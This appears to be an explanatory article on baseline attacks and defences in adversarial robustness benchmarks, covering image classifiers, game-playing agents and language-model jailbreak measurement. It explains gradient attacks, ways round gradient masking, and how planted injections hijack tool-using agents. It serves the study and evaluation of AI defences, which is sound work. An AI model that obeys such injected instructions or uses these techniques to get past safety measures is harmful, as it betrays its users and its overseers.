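# Baseline attacks and defences in adversarial robustness benchmarks

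## What are baseline attacks and baseline defences?

Machine-learning systems can fail on inputs that someone has altered to make them fail. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working on such inputs, and an adversarial robustness benchmark measures it by running attacks against systems and counting the failures. The counts are hard to interpret on their own, so benchmark organisers usually add simple entries for comparison. A baseline attack is a simple attack that organisers or authors run to give other attacks a result to beat. A baseline defence, or reference defence, does the same for other defences, and is often an ordinary system with no protection.

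A small, well-documented set of baselines comes from a competition that Google Brain held in 2017 at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how it worked. Entrants submitted either a program that altered photographs or a classifier meant to label altered photographs correctly, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Entrants began with a development kit that contained 1,000 labelled photographs and some working examples. One sample attack copied each image unchanged, another added random noise, and a third changed the image in a single step computed from a neural network's gradient. The sample defence was an unprotected copy of Inception, a standard image classifier. The kit also had a script that ran all the attacks against all the defences and computed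 the scores, so entrants could measure how the baselines performed before building their own programs.

### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input modified, usually very slightly, with the intention of making a system err. Kurakin and colleagues require only the intention, so a modified photograph still counts even if the classifier labels it correctly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, reserve the term for inputs that do cause an error. They also note that papers differ on whether the classifier must have labelled the original correctly. This affects the score of the no-op attack, which returns its input unchanged. If any wrong label counts as a success, the no-op attack succeeds on every image the classifier already gets wrong. If the original label must have been right, the attack scores zero against any classifier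 that always gives the same answer to the same image.

A defence is tested against an attack under a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without a threat model, because the claim is either impossible or trivial to refute.

An attack is non-targeted if it aims for any wrong label and targeted if it aims for a particular one. In malware detection, for instance, a defender may care only about malicious programs that are labelled harmless. The 2017 competition had a separate track for each kind of attack, and the kit's sample targeted attack took one step towards the chosen label.

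An attacker with white-box access knows the whole system, including its architecture and every parameter. An attacker with black-box access knows little or none of this, though some threat models permit queries, in which the attacker submits inputs and observes the outputs. The 2017 rules did not permit queries, so attack programs had to compute their gradients on another network and rely on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one network to fool others.

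The perturbation budget, usually written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change that the rules allow, and it needs a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Two norms are common. For an original image $x$ and an altered image $x'$ they are

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i-x_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}.$$

An $L_\infty$ budget limits how far any single colour value may move, while an $L_2$ budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, however the attacker spreads the change. The images in the 2017 competition were 299 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in total. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew an $L_\infty$ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Moving every value by 16 steps gives an $L_2$ distance of about 32.5 when colour values run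 from 0 to 1. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of that size could instead turn some 350 black pixels white and leave the other 89,000 unchanged, which the $L_\infty$ rule forbids.

Real attackers are not bound by such a norm, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited. They still defend it, arguing that it is precise enough to measure and that a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

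Three numbers describe a result. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a system handles correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still handles correctly under attack. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds, as the benchmark defines success. True robust accuracy depends on the most damaging permitted change to each input, which is usually impossible to compute. Benchmarks instead report accuracy under the attacks that were tried, which is an upper bound on the true figure.

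### Reference attacks, from nothing upwards

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem in one line. Let $\theta$ stand for the classifier's parameters, $y$ for the correct label, $S$ for the set of changes within the budget, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker wants the change $\delta$ that achieves

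$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The usual reference attacks are all attempts at this maximum, and they differ in what they may use to look for it.

| Reference attack | What it uses | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | Nothing | None |
| Random noise | The budget | One random draw |
| Random search | The budget and the target's answers | Thousands of draws |
| One gradient step | The budget and a gradient of the loss | One gradient |
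| Many gradient steps | The budget and a fresh gradient at each step | Tens to thousands of gradients |
| Adaptive attack | Anything in the threat model, including how the defence works | A researcher's time, besides the computing |

The no-op attack sets $\delta$ to zero. A random-noise attack picks a random point in $S$ without using any information about the target. CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks, implements this by drawing a number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for every colour value, adding it, and clipping the result to the valid range. In a code comment, its programmers call this a weak attack and add that repeating it gives random search, in which the attacker makes many draws and keeps any that work. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 draws per image.

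An attacker can use a gradient to find which way to push each colour value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A change $\eta$ to the input $x$ shifts the model's output by $w^\top \eta$, where $w$ is the list of weights. If no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shift comes from moving every value by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ input values and weights of average size $m$, the output then moves by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$ even though no single change exceeds $\varepsilon$, so in an image with hundreds of thousands of values, changes too small to see can shift the output a great deal.

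Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same trick to work. They replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss and called the result the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Computing the gradient takes one pass of backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. For a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM finds exactly the worst permitted change, and with a budget of 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deeper network that classified all ten digits, FGSM only approximates the worst change, but it still caused errors on 89.4% of the images. These results are from 2014, on undefended models. Carlini and colleagues point out that Goodfellow and colleagues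 proposed FGSM to demonstrate linearity, not as a strong test, and that many defences stop it almost completely. They advise against evaluating a defence with FGSM alone.

Since the linear approximation holds only near the starting point, the obvious improvement is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this under the name of the basic iterative method, pulling the image back inside the budget whenever a step left it. Mądry and colleagues began instead from a random point within the budget, and their version is the one that most people mean by projected gradient descent (PGD):

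$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ projects the image to the nearest point that the budget allows. The attack climbs the loss, which is equivalent to descending on its negative, hence "descent" in the name. In their competition report, Kurakin and colleagues object to the name because the basic iterative method also projects and differs only in where it starts.

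The 2016 experiments showed the gain from iteration. They used an undefended Inception network and all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budgets, but barely improved as the budget grew to 32 pixel-value steps out of 255. The basic iterative method did more damage at every budget below 48. At a budget of 16, it needed 20 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM. The paper's baseline is the network's accuracy on unmodified images, which amounts to a no-op attack, though the paper doesn't call it that.

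PGD's absolute strength is harder to judge. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Even if that is true, there could be a rare, much more damaging change to an image that gradients do not lead to. The conjecture also depends on the gradients being informative, and a defence can make them uninformative.

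Some defences round off or filter each image before classifying it, in a way that makes the gradient through the filter zero or undefined. PGD then has no direction to follow and fails, even though adversarial inputs still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the filter can get round it by running the real filter when computing the classifier's output, but treating the filter as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. This is roughly true of a filter that only removes noise. An attack designed against a particular defence, like this one, is called an adaptive attack, and Carlini and colleagues think a robustness evaluation without one is of very limited use. An organiser cannot write an adaptive attack in advance for a defence that nobody has seen, so starter kits seldom include one, and their fixed baselines fall short of that standard.

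### Reference defences

There are fewer baseline defences than baseline attacks. The weakest is the undefended model, such as the plain Inception classifier in the 2017 kit. It shows how much damage an attack does without any defence.

The next baseline up is a standard published defence, which a new proposal ought to beat. For image classifiers this has usually been some form of adversarial training. The trainer attacks the network during training, replaces training images with the altered versions, and adjusts the parameters so that the network classifies those correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as minimising over $\theta$ the attacker's maximum loss, averaged over the data, and use PGD for the inner maximisation. The 2017 organisers' baselines included an adversarially trained network as well as the unprotected one in the kit.

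Another baseline is the trivial defence, which resists attack by being useless. If a classifier gives every image the same label, no change to the input can alter its answer, and a system that refuses every input is just as hard to fool. Kurakin and colleagues mention a less extreme example, shallow RBF (radial basis function) networks, which resist attack well on handwritten digits but read clean digits much less accurately than deep networks do. All of these defences can be detected by measuring clean accuracy, so robust accuracy is almost impossible to interpret when reported without it. Some contests penalise such defences in their rules. In AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, any legitimate input that a model failed to classify counted as a success for the attacker.

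Both lists also apply to language models, though some of the names change. The usual attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The no-op attack becomes the direct request, which is the harmful request unmodified. A language model's output is normally partly random, so the model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. This allows a further baseline, repeated sampling, which sends the unmodified request many times and counts a success if any response complies. Repeated sampling has no counterpart for an ordinary image classifier. The trivial defence is a model that refuses everything.

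### Two jobs

Baselines show how much of a score is due to the attack or defence being tested. If a classifier mislabels 6 of every 100 unmodified photographs, an attack that earns a point for each wrong label would score 6 without changing any of them, so only the points above 6 measure its effect. Similarly, a defence's benefit is its robust accuracy minus the undefended model's accuracy under the same attacks.

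Baselines also help researchers check that the scoring works, because a surprising score may reflect a faulty implementation rather than the method being tested. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) built CleverHans for this reason. They explain in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that high accuracy under attack may mean either a robust model or a weak implementation of the attack, and that results from different implementations are not comparable. Similarly, a high attack success rate may only mean that somebody implemented the defence badly. A baseline whose correct result is known beforehand helps to tell these explanations apart. The no-op attack has to reproduce the clean error rate, and a competent gradient attack has to break an undefended network. If the gradient attack cannot do so, the fault lies in the attack or the code around it, and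 its failure against a defended network is not evidence that the defence works.

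## What does an attack that changes nothing measure?

A no-op attack rarely scores zero. Its score includes every failure that would have happened anyway, and the score of any other attack on the same system includes most of those failures too. For an image classifier, the no-op score comes from ordinary mistakes. For a language model, it comes from harmful requests that the model answers when asked plainly, and from errors in deciding what counts as harmful. For a game-playing program, it comes from games lost to opponents that are not trying to exploit it.

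### Classifiers

Take a benchmark that counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker. Let $e$ be the clean error, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong before the attack. Let $b$ be the share that it gets right before the attack and wrong afterwards, which are the images the attack newly breaks. Some images may go the other way, from wrong to right, and $r$ is the share that the attack accidentally repairs in this manner. After the attack, the wrong images are those that were wrong and stayed wrong, $e-r$, plus the newly broken ones. So

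$$\text{ASR} = e + b - r.$$

A no-op attack breaks nothing and repairs nothing, which leaves $\text{ASR} = e$.

Suppose a classifier has an error of 8% on clean images and 30% under attack, and the attack corrects none of the original mistakes. The attack then adds 22 percentage points of error. The classifier got 92% of the clean images right, so the attack caused it to misclassify 22/92, or 23.9%, of those.

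Repairs make this less certain. From the two totals, 8% and 30%, we can only work out that $b-r$ is 22 points. If the attack had repaired all 8 points' worth of mislabelled images, it would have had to break 30 points' worth of correct ones, or 32.6% of them, to reach the same score. To measure $b$ and $r$ separately, an organiser has to record each image's label before and after the attack. A perfect attacker would never repair anything, because leaving a mislabelled image alone is always within the budget and already counts as a success. But without queries, as in the 2017 competition, a real attack program cannot know which images to leave alone.

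If only the images that the classifier first got right count, the ASR is $b/(1-e)$ and the no-op attack scores zero. This is a cleaner measure of the attack, but a misleading one for comparing defences, because each defence is scored on a different set of images. Here are two invented classifiers, each tested on 100 images:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 92 | 70 |
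| Newly broken by the attack | 23 | 14 |
| No-op ASR, all images | 8% | 30% |
| ASR, all images | 31% | 44% |
| ASR, initially correct images only | 25% | 20% |

Classifier B looks more robust than A in the last row, although it gets 56 images right under attack and A gets 69. B misclassifies 30 images before the attack, probably the harder ones, and the last row excludes them. An organiser could instead keep only the images that every entrant classifies correctly before the attack, which gives all the defences the same test, but an easy one. Reporting the clean error next to the ASR on all images avoids both problems, and readers can still calculate the conditional figure, at least when repairs are rare.

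Clean errors usually add little to the success rate of a targeted attack. A targeted no-op succeeds only if the classifier already mistakes the input for the label the attacker wanted. With 1,000 possible labels, a target drawn at random from the 999 wrong ones, and a clean error of 8%, the no-op succeeds on 8%/999 of images, or about one in 12,500. With ten labels, it would succeed on about 0.9%. With only two labels, targeted and non-targeted attacks are the same. If a malware detector labels 8% of malicious programs as harmless, an attacker who submits malicious programs unmodified succeeds 8% of the time, even though the attack targets the specific label "harmless".

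### The test set attack

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues used the no-op attack to criticise the field's choice of threat model. They looked at well over fifty papers that proposed or tested defences against small perturbations. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a budget. These rules allow the attacker to return the image unaltered and hope that the classifier gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack because its success rate is the error rate on the test set, the labelled data held back from training. Every defence they surveyed had some test error and was therefore vulnerable to this attack.

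Many of the defences also increased test error. Gilmer and colleagues cite 11 papers for this, including the one in which Mądry and colleagues proposed PGD training. The test set attack succeeds more often against these defended models than against the undefended ones. If a defence raises test error from 5% to 13%, an attacker who can keep submitting new images needs about 8 tries on average to find a mistake, instead of 20.

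People do attack systems with unmodified inputs. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of users fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a photograph contains a hot dog. Some users staged their pictures, such as one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, but others fooled the app with an ordinary granola bar or traffic cone. They didn't need to know anything about machine learning or perturb the images.

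Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his co-authors about how much this matters, and the paper prints his view separately. He argued that for security, the number of errors is usually less important than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and reuse them on other models. He gave the example of FGSM, whose images make up a tiny fraction of all possible images. An attacker can generate them directly, and they nearly always work on most undefended models. In his view, researchers should trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often they expect an attacker to be present.

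That trade can be written down. Suppose a defence costs $c$ points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains $g$ points on attacked ones, and that a share $p$ of inputs come from attackers. The defence pays for itself when $pg > (1-p)c$, which means when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

The paper reproduces a comparison in which a model trained by adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, beat an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. By the formula, the gain under attack must have been about 13 times the loss on clean images. The attack took 10 gradient steps, and a stronger one would have reduced the gain and raised the threshold.

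Like Gilmer and colleagues, I would not treat the test set attack as a reason to prefer the model with the lower clean error. They mention earlier work on a high-dimensional synthetic dataset, where an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. The no-op score there was practically zero. This score is only a lower bound on the success rate a competent attacker can expect.

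### Direct requests to language models

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a transformation $\tau$, such as adding a suffix or encoding the text, applied to a harmful prompt $P$. It treats the direct request as the identity transformation, $\tau(P) = P$. The direct request's score ought to be the share of harmful prompts that the model answers when asked plainly, which corresponds to a classifier's clean error. Sending each prompt many times would raise the score, so the direct-request figures below are for one response per prompt.

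In practice the score also includes errors in judging the responses. A program can check an image classifier's answer against the test image's label, but a language model's response has no such label, so a judge has to decide whether it is harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model, and all of these make mistakes.

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, the one that a perfect judge would report. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected result for one response per prompt is

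$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If the model never complies, $\alpha$ is zero and the benchmark reports the judge's false-positive rate. Rearranging the formula gives the true rate that an observed one implies:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

If a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, an observed ASR of 12% implies a true rate of (0.12 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 2.5%. Out of every 1,000 prompts, the judge counts 120 successes, of which about 22 are real and 98 are refusals or harmless answers that it misclassified. On a set of 160 prompts, chance alone could move the observed 12% by about 5 points in either direction, so the implied true rate could be anything from zero to about 9%, even if the judge's error rates were known exactly.

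It is tempting to deal with all this by subtracting the direct-request score from the jailbreak's score. If the judge's error rates are the same in both runs, the false-positive term largely cancels and

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{attack}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{direct}} = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(\alpha_{\text{attack}} - \alpha_{\text{direct}}).$$

With the judge above, the measured difference is 80% of its true size, so the direction of the error is at least known. But the judge's error rates often differ between the jailbreak and the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Mei and colleagues, who found that common judges mistake certain hallucinated responses for successes. Jailbreaks that append strings of gibberish may well produce more of these responses than a plain request does, and the subtraction would then count the judge's extra mistakes as successes for the jailbreak. In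 a more extreme case, Huang and colleagues found that their judge flagged responses containing only an end-of-text marker, which they filtered out.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the models under test. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example with two models that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, which gives 60%. The second model therefore appears 14 points worse, although the two are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. One jailbreak's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge,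 but 64% and 36% with a judge built on ChatGPT.

### Prompts that break no rule

A high direct-request ASR may be due to a problem with the prompts. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories, meant to violate the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. The direct-request ASR ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, both small open models from 2023. In some categories, including adult content, it was between 0.8 and 0.94.

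Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They then compared each of the ten prompts on political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. By their reading, complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, arguably for seven, and not for two. Several prompts asked only whether the model *could* do something forbidden. One asked for campaign materials without mentioning politics, and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request. Llama 3 refused the one clearly violating prompt, which asked for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

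This undercuts one of Chu and colleagues' conclusions, that jailbreaks succeed most often on political prompts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. A jailbreak can hardly fail on a question the model was always willing to answer. It is less clear how much of the 0.31 to 0.52 comes from harmless prompts, because Chouldechova and colleagues examined only one category in full and borderline cases depend on how strictly one reads the policy. Real compliance and judge error may also contribute to the score. The high direct-request score still revealed the problem, which would have been hidden if Chu and colleagues had reported only the jailbreaks' scores.

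Subtracting the direct request's score corrects for harmless prompts better than for a biased judge. If a fifth of the prompts are harmless and the model answers them with or without the jailbreak, they add 20 points to both scores and cancel out. But they also reduce how much the jailbreak can gain. An attack that succeeds on half of the harmful prompts, against a model that otherwise refuses all of them, would improve on the direct request by only 40 points instead of 50.

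### Reporting the gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has made this subtraction the main result of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. Testers first grade each system's safety without an attack, using the existing AILuminate v1.0 benchmark for language models and a separate test suite for models that also accept images. They then apply publicly known jailbreaks and grade the responses by the same rubric. MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap and reports it for each type of hazard and overall. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which covers text-to-text systems, labels the score without an attack "naïve Safety".

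None of the 39 models tested had a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating, so well-known jailbreaks had some effect on all of them, even though developers have had ample opportunity to train against these attacks. The finding is modest because even a tiny gap would count, and version 0.5 is a draft release that does not identify the systems.

Readers also need the two scores behind a gap to interpret it. Suppose an attack lowers one system's rate of safe responses from 98% to 80%, and another's from 60% to 50%. The first system is much safer both with and without the attack, but it had more safe responses to lose, and its gap is larger, at 18 points against 10.

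The same approach applies to agents, language models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by planting instructions, called an injection, in something the agent will read. The no-op attack is the same task with no injection. The attacker usually wants a particular action, such as forwarding a certain file, that the agent should almost never perform unprompted, so the no-op should score near zero, as a targeted no-op does on images. If it scores higher, the attacker's goal probably overlaps with the user's task, or the check for success is too loose. Runs without an injection also show how many tasks the agent completes normally. The hijacking rate has to be reported with that figure, because an agent can avoid being hijacked by doing nothing at all.

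### Opponents that do nothing

In a game, the attacker plays against the victim, which sees whatever the attacker does, rather than altering an input. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of attack in simulated contests between two robots. The victims had learned by self-play, playing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues then trained an adversary against each fixed victim for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for winning.

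The adversaries won in odd ways. In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and won 86% of the time.

The adversarial blocker beat the runner 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker trained by self-play, so its advantage was 39 points. In a sumo contest between humanoid robots, the adversary won 62% and 45% of its matches against two of the three victims. Ordinary opponents did better against both, so the 62% win rate is not evidence of a successful attack.

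Gleave and colleagues used the other baseline to test whether the robot writhing on the floor confused the victim only because it was unlike anything the victim had met in training. They ran one opponent that applied no force to its joints and another that moved at random. Both won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. The researchers concluded that most victims cope with unfamiliar behaviour unless somebody has optimised it against them.

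The strongest evidence that strangeness alone does not defeat the victim comes from You Shall Not Pass. A limp blocker wins that game if the runner fails to reach the line, but the runner almost always got past. Humanoid sumo is a weaker test because a robot that falls over loses at once, so a limp opponent could hardly win however confused the victim was. In a third game, a penalty shoot-out called Kick and Defend, the lifeless and random opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time. A goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, so much of this may be the kicker missing, the equivalent of a high clean error. An adversarial goalkeeper's win rate therefore has to be compared with that of the lifeless and random goalkeepers.

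A further control showed that the adversary won through what the runner saw, not because the fallen blocker was in the way. Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by fixing that part of its input at a typical starting value. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, but it lost to an ordinary blocker 78% of the time, up from 47% before it was blinded.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo can choose a move from its neural network alone or search ahead first. Search is measured in visits, the number of positions KataGo considers per move. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo used,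 it scored no points for territory it had effectively won if a few enemy stones were still scattered there.

Wang and colleagues also wrote four simple attacks by hand, modelled on the trained adversary's behaviour. *Edge* played random moves as close to the outside of the board as it could, *Spiral* did so in a fixed anticlockwise order, *Random* played anywhere legal, and *Mirror Go* played the opponent's last move reflected across a diagonal. Each attack passed if KataGo had just passed and passing in reply would win.

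*Edge* won 45% of games when KataGo played black without search. An earlier version of KataGo, about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game without search to both *Edge* and *Random*. These results make the first adversary seem less impressive. Training it took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, but *Edge* won almost half as often by playing random moves near the edge, with no training. All four attacks stopped working well once KataGo used at least 4 visits of search.

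Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer affect the result. None of the four simple attacks worked well against this defended version, even when it played without search, and only *Mirror Go* won the occasional game. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games. This suggests that the simple attacks had also been winning because KataGo passed early. A second adversary, trained against the defended version, won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% when it used 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. This adversary won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

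The baselines rule out some explanations for the second adversary's success. Peculiar play alone no longer beat KataGo, and the adversary was not a strong Go player, because human amateurs could beat it. Wang and colleagues take the failure of the hand-written attacks as evidence that the adversary had learned a relatively sophisticated exploit. That is fair, but four hand-written rules are a small sample of the simple attacks someone might try. One of the authors, an expert Go player, learned the exploit by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

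## What does random noise measure, and why is it so much weaker than an optimised attack?

A random-noise attack measures how well a system copes with a change of the permitted size that wasn't chosen to cause errors. Any errors it adds to the no-op score are due to the size of the change. An optimised attack has the same budget, so any errors it adds beyond those from noise are due to the direction of the change, meaning which values go up, which go down and by how much.

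The direction of a change to an image usually matters far more than its size. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel handwritten digits, and searched for the smallest change that would make a network misread each image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical change of 0.058 per pixel was enough to make a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misread every training image. They also tested Gaussian noise, which adds an independent draw from a bell curve to every pixel. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3, about five times the adversarial change, caused errors on 5% of images. At a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them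 correctly.

The noise results also help to interpret transfer between networks. The images that fooled the 100-unit network caused 6.6% errors in a similar network with 200 units per layer. This effect is small but probably real, because noise of 0.1 caused no errors. The same images had no visible effect on a linear classifier that Szegedy and colleagues had constrained heavily during training. It got 21.1% of them wrong, compared with 21.2% of the unmodified training images and 18.3% with noise of 0.1.

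### The gap in a linear classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why many tiny changes add up when they all push the output in the same direction. The same model shows why random changes mostly cancel out. The model computes $w^\top x + b$ for an image $x$ with $d$ values, and gives one label if the result is positive and another if it is negative. The output's distance from zero is the image's margin, and an attack succeeds if it shifts the output past zero.

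Under an $L_2$ budget, the best change points along $w$, towards the boundary. A change of length $\rho$ in that direction shifts the output by $\rho\|w\|_2$. A random change of the same length is nearly at right angles to $w$, so it usually shifts the output much less. If a random vector of length 1 is split into components along $d$ perpendicular axes, one of which lies along $w$, the squares of the components add up to 1. Each square has the same average, which must be $1/d$. The component along $w$ is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and a random change needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times the length of the best one to shift the output as far. For a colour image 224 pixels square, $d$ is 150,528 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388.

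Under an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the best change is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues used, with every value's change aligned with its weight. It shifts the output by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose an attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ but picks each sign by tossing a coin. The shifts from individual values are independent and average zero, so their variances add up to $\varepsilon^2\sum_i w_i^2$, and the total has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The advantage of the aligned change is

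$$\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\varepsilon\|w\|_2} = \frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}.$$

If the weights are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $s$, their average absolute value is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Then $\|w\|_1$ is about $ds\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $\|w\|_2$ is about $s\sqrt{d}$, which makes the ratio

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}} \approx 310$$

for the 224-pixel image. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, derive the same factor, up to a constant, for noise drawn uniformly from the budget. They also give an example in which the gap disappears. If a classifier looks at only one value and ignores the rest, there is nothing to align, and an optimised attack has little advantage over a random one. The gap is widest, at $\sqrt{d}$, when all the weights have the same absolute value.

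If an image's margin is 1% of the largest shift the budget allows, an aligned attack needs only a hundredth of its budget to change the label. For random-sign noise, the same margin is 310/100, or 3.1, standard deviations, which a bell curve exceeds on one side in about 0.1% of draws. Noise would change the label in about 38% of draws if the margin were 0.1% of the aligned shift, and almost never if it were 5%. An aligned attack would succeed in all three cases. A single draw of noise therefore identifies images that are already very close to the boundary.

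### Deep networks

A deep network is not linear, but the boundary between two labels may be almost flat near a given image, and then much the same argument applies. To see how flat it has to be, let $r$ be the distance from the image to the nearest point on the boundary. A random change has to travel about $\sqrt{d}\,r$ to reach a flat boundary, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. Over a sideways distance $s$, a surface with radius of curvature $R$ bends away from a plane by about $s^2/2R$. Substituting $s = \sqrt{d}\,r$ gives a bend of $dr^2/2R$, which is small compared with $r$ only if $R$ is much larger than $dr/2$. If the boundary curves towards the image more strongly than this, noise reaches it sooner than the linear formula predicts, and if it curves away, noise may never reach it.

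Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that the $\sqrt{d}$ gap holds, up to constant factors, for any classifier whose boundaries are flat enough. This flatness condition applies to the boundary between each pair of nearby labels, so it allows sharp corners where three labels meet. It is still very strict, because for purely random noise on a 224 × 224 colour image, the radius of curvature must be more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary.

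The curvature of a surface in 150,528 dimensions is hard to measure, so Fawzi and colleagues looked at two-dimensional slices, which were fairly flat, and tested a prediction of the theory. For each image, they picked $m$ random directions and searched for the smallest change using only those directions that fooled the network. They call this semi-random noise, which is random noise when $m=1$ and an ordinary adversarial attack when $m=d$. The theory predicts that the change must be $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. With 1% of the dimensions, for example, it should be 10 times as long, which may still be too small to see.

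The experiments covered four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each and $m$ ranging from a quarter to a hundredth of $d$. The average length was always between 1 and 1.1 times the prediction. One demonstration used a change built entirely from scattered copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It made a network label a photograph "pineapple", although the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

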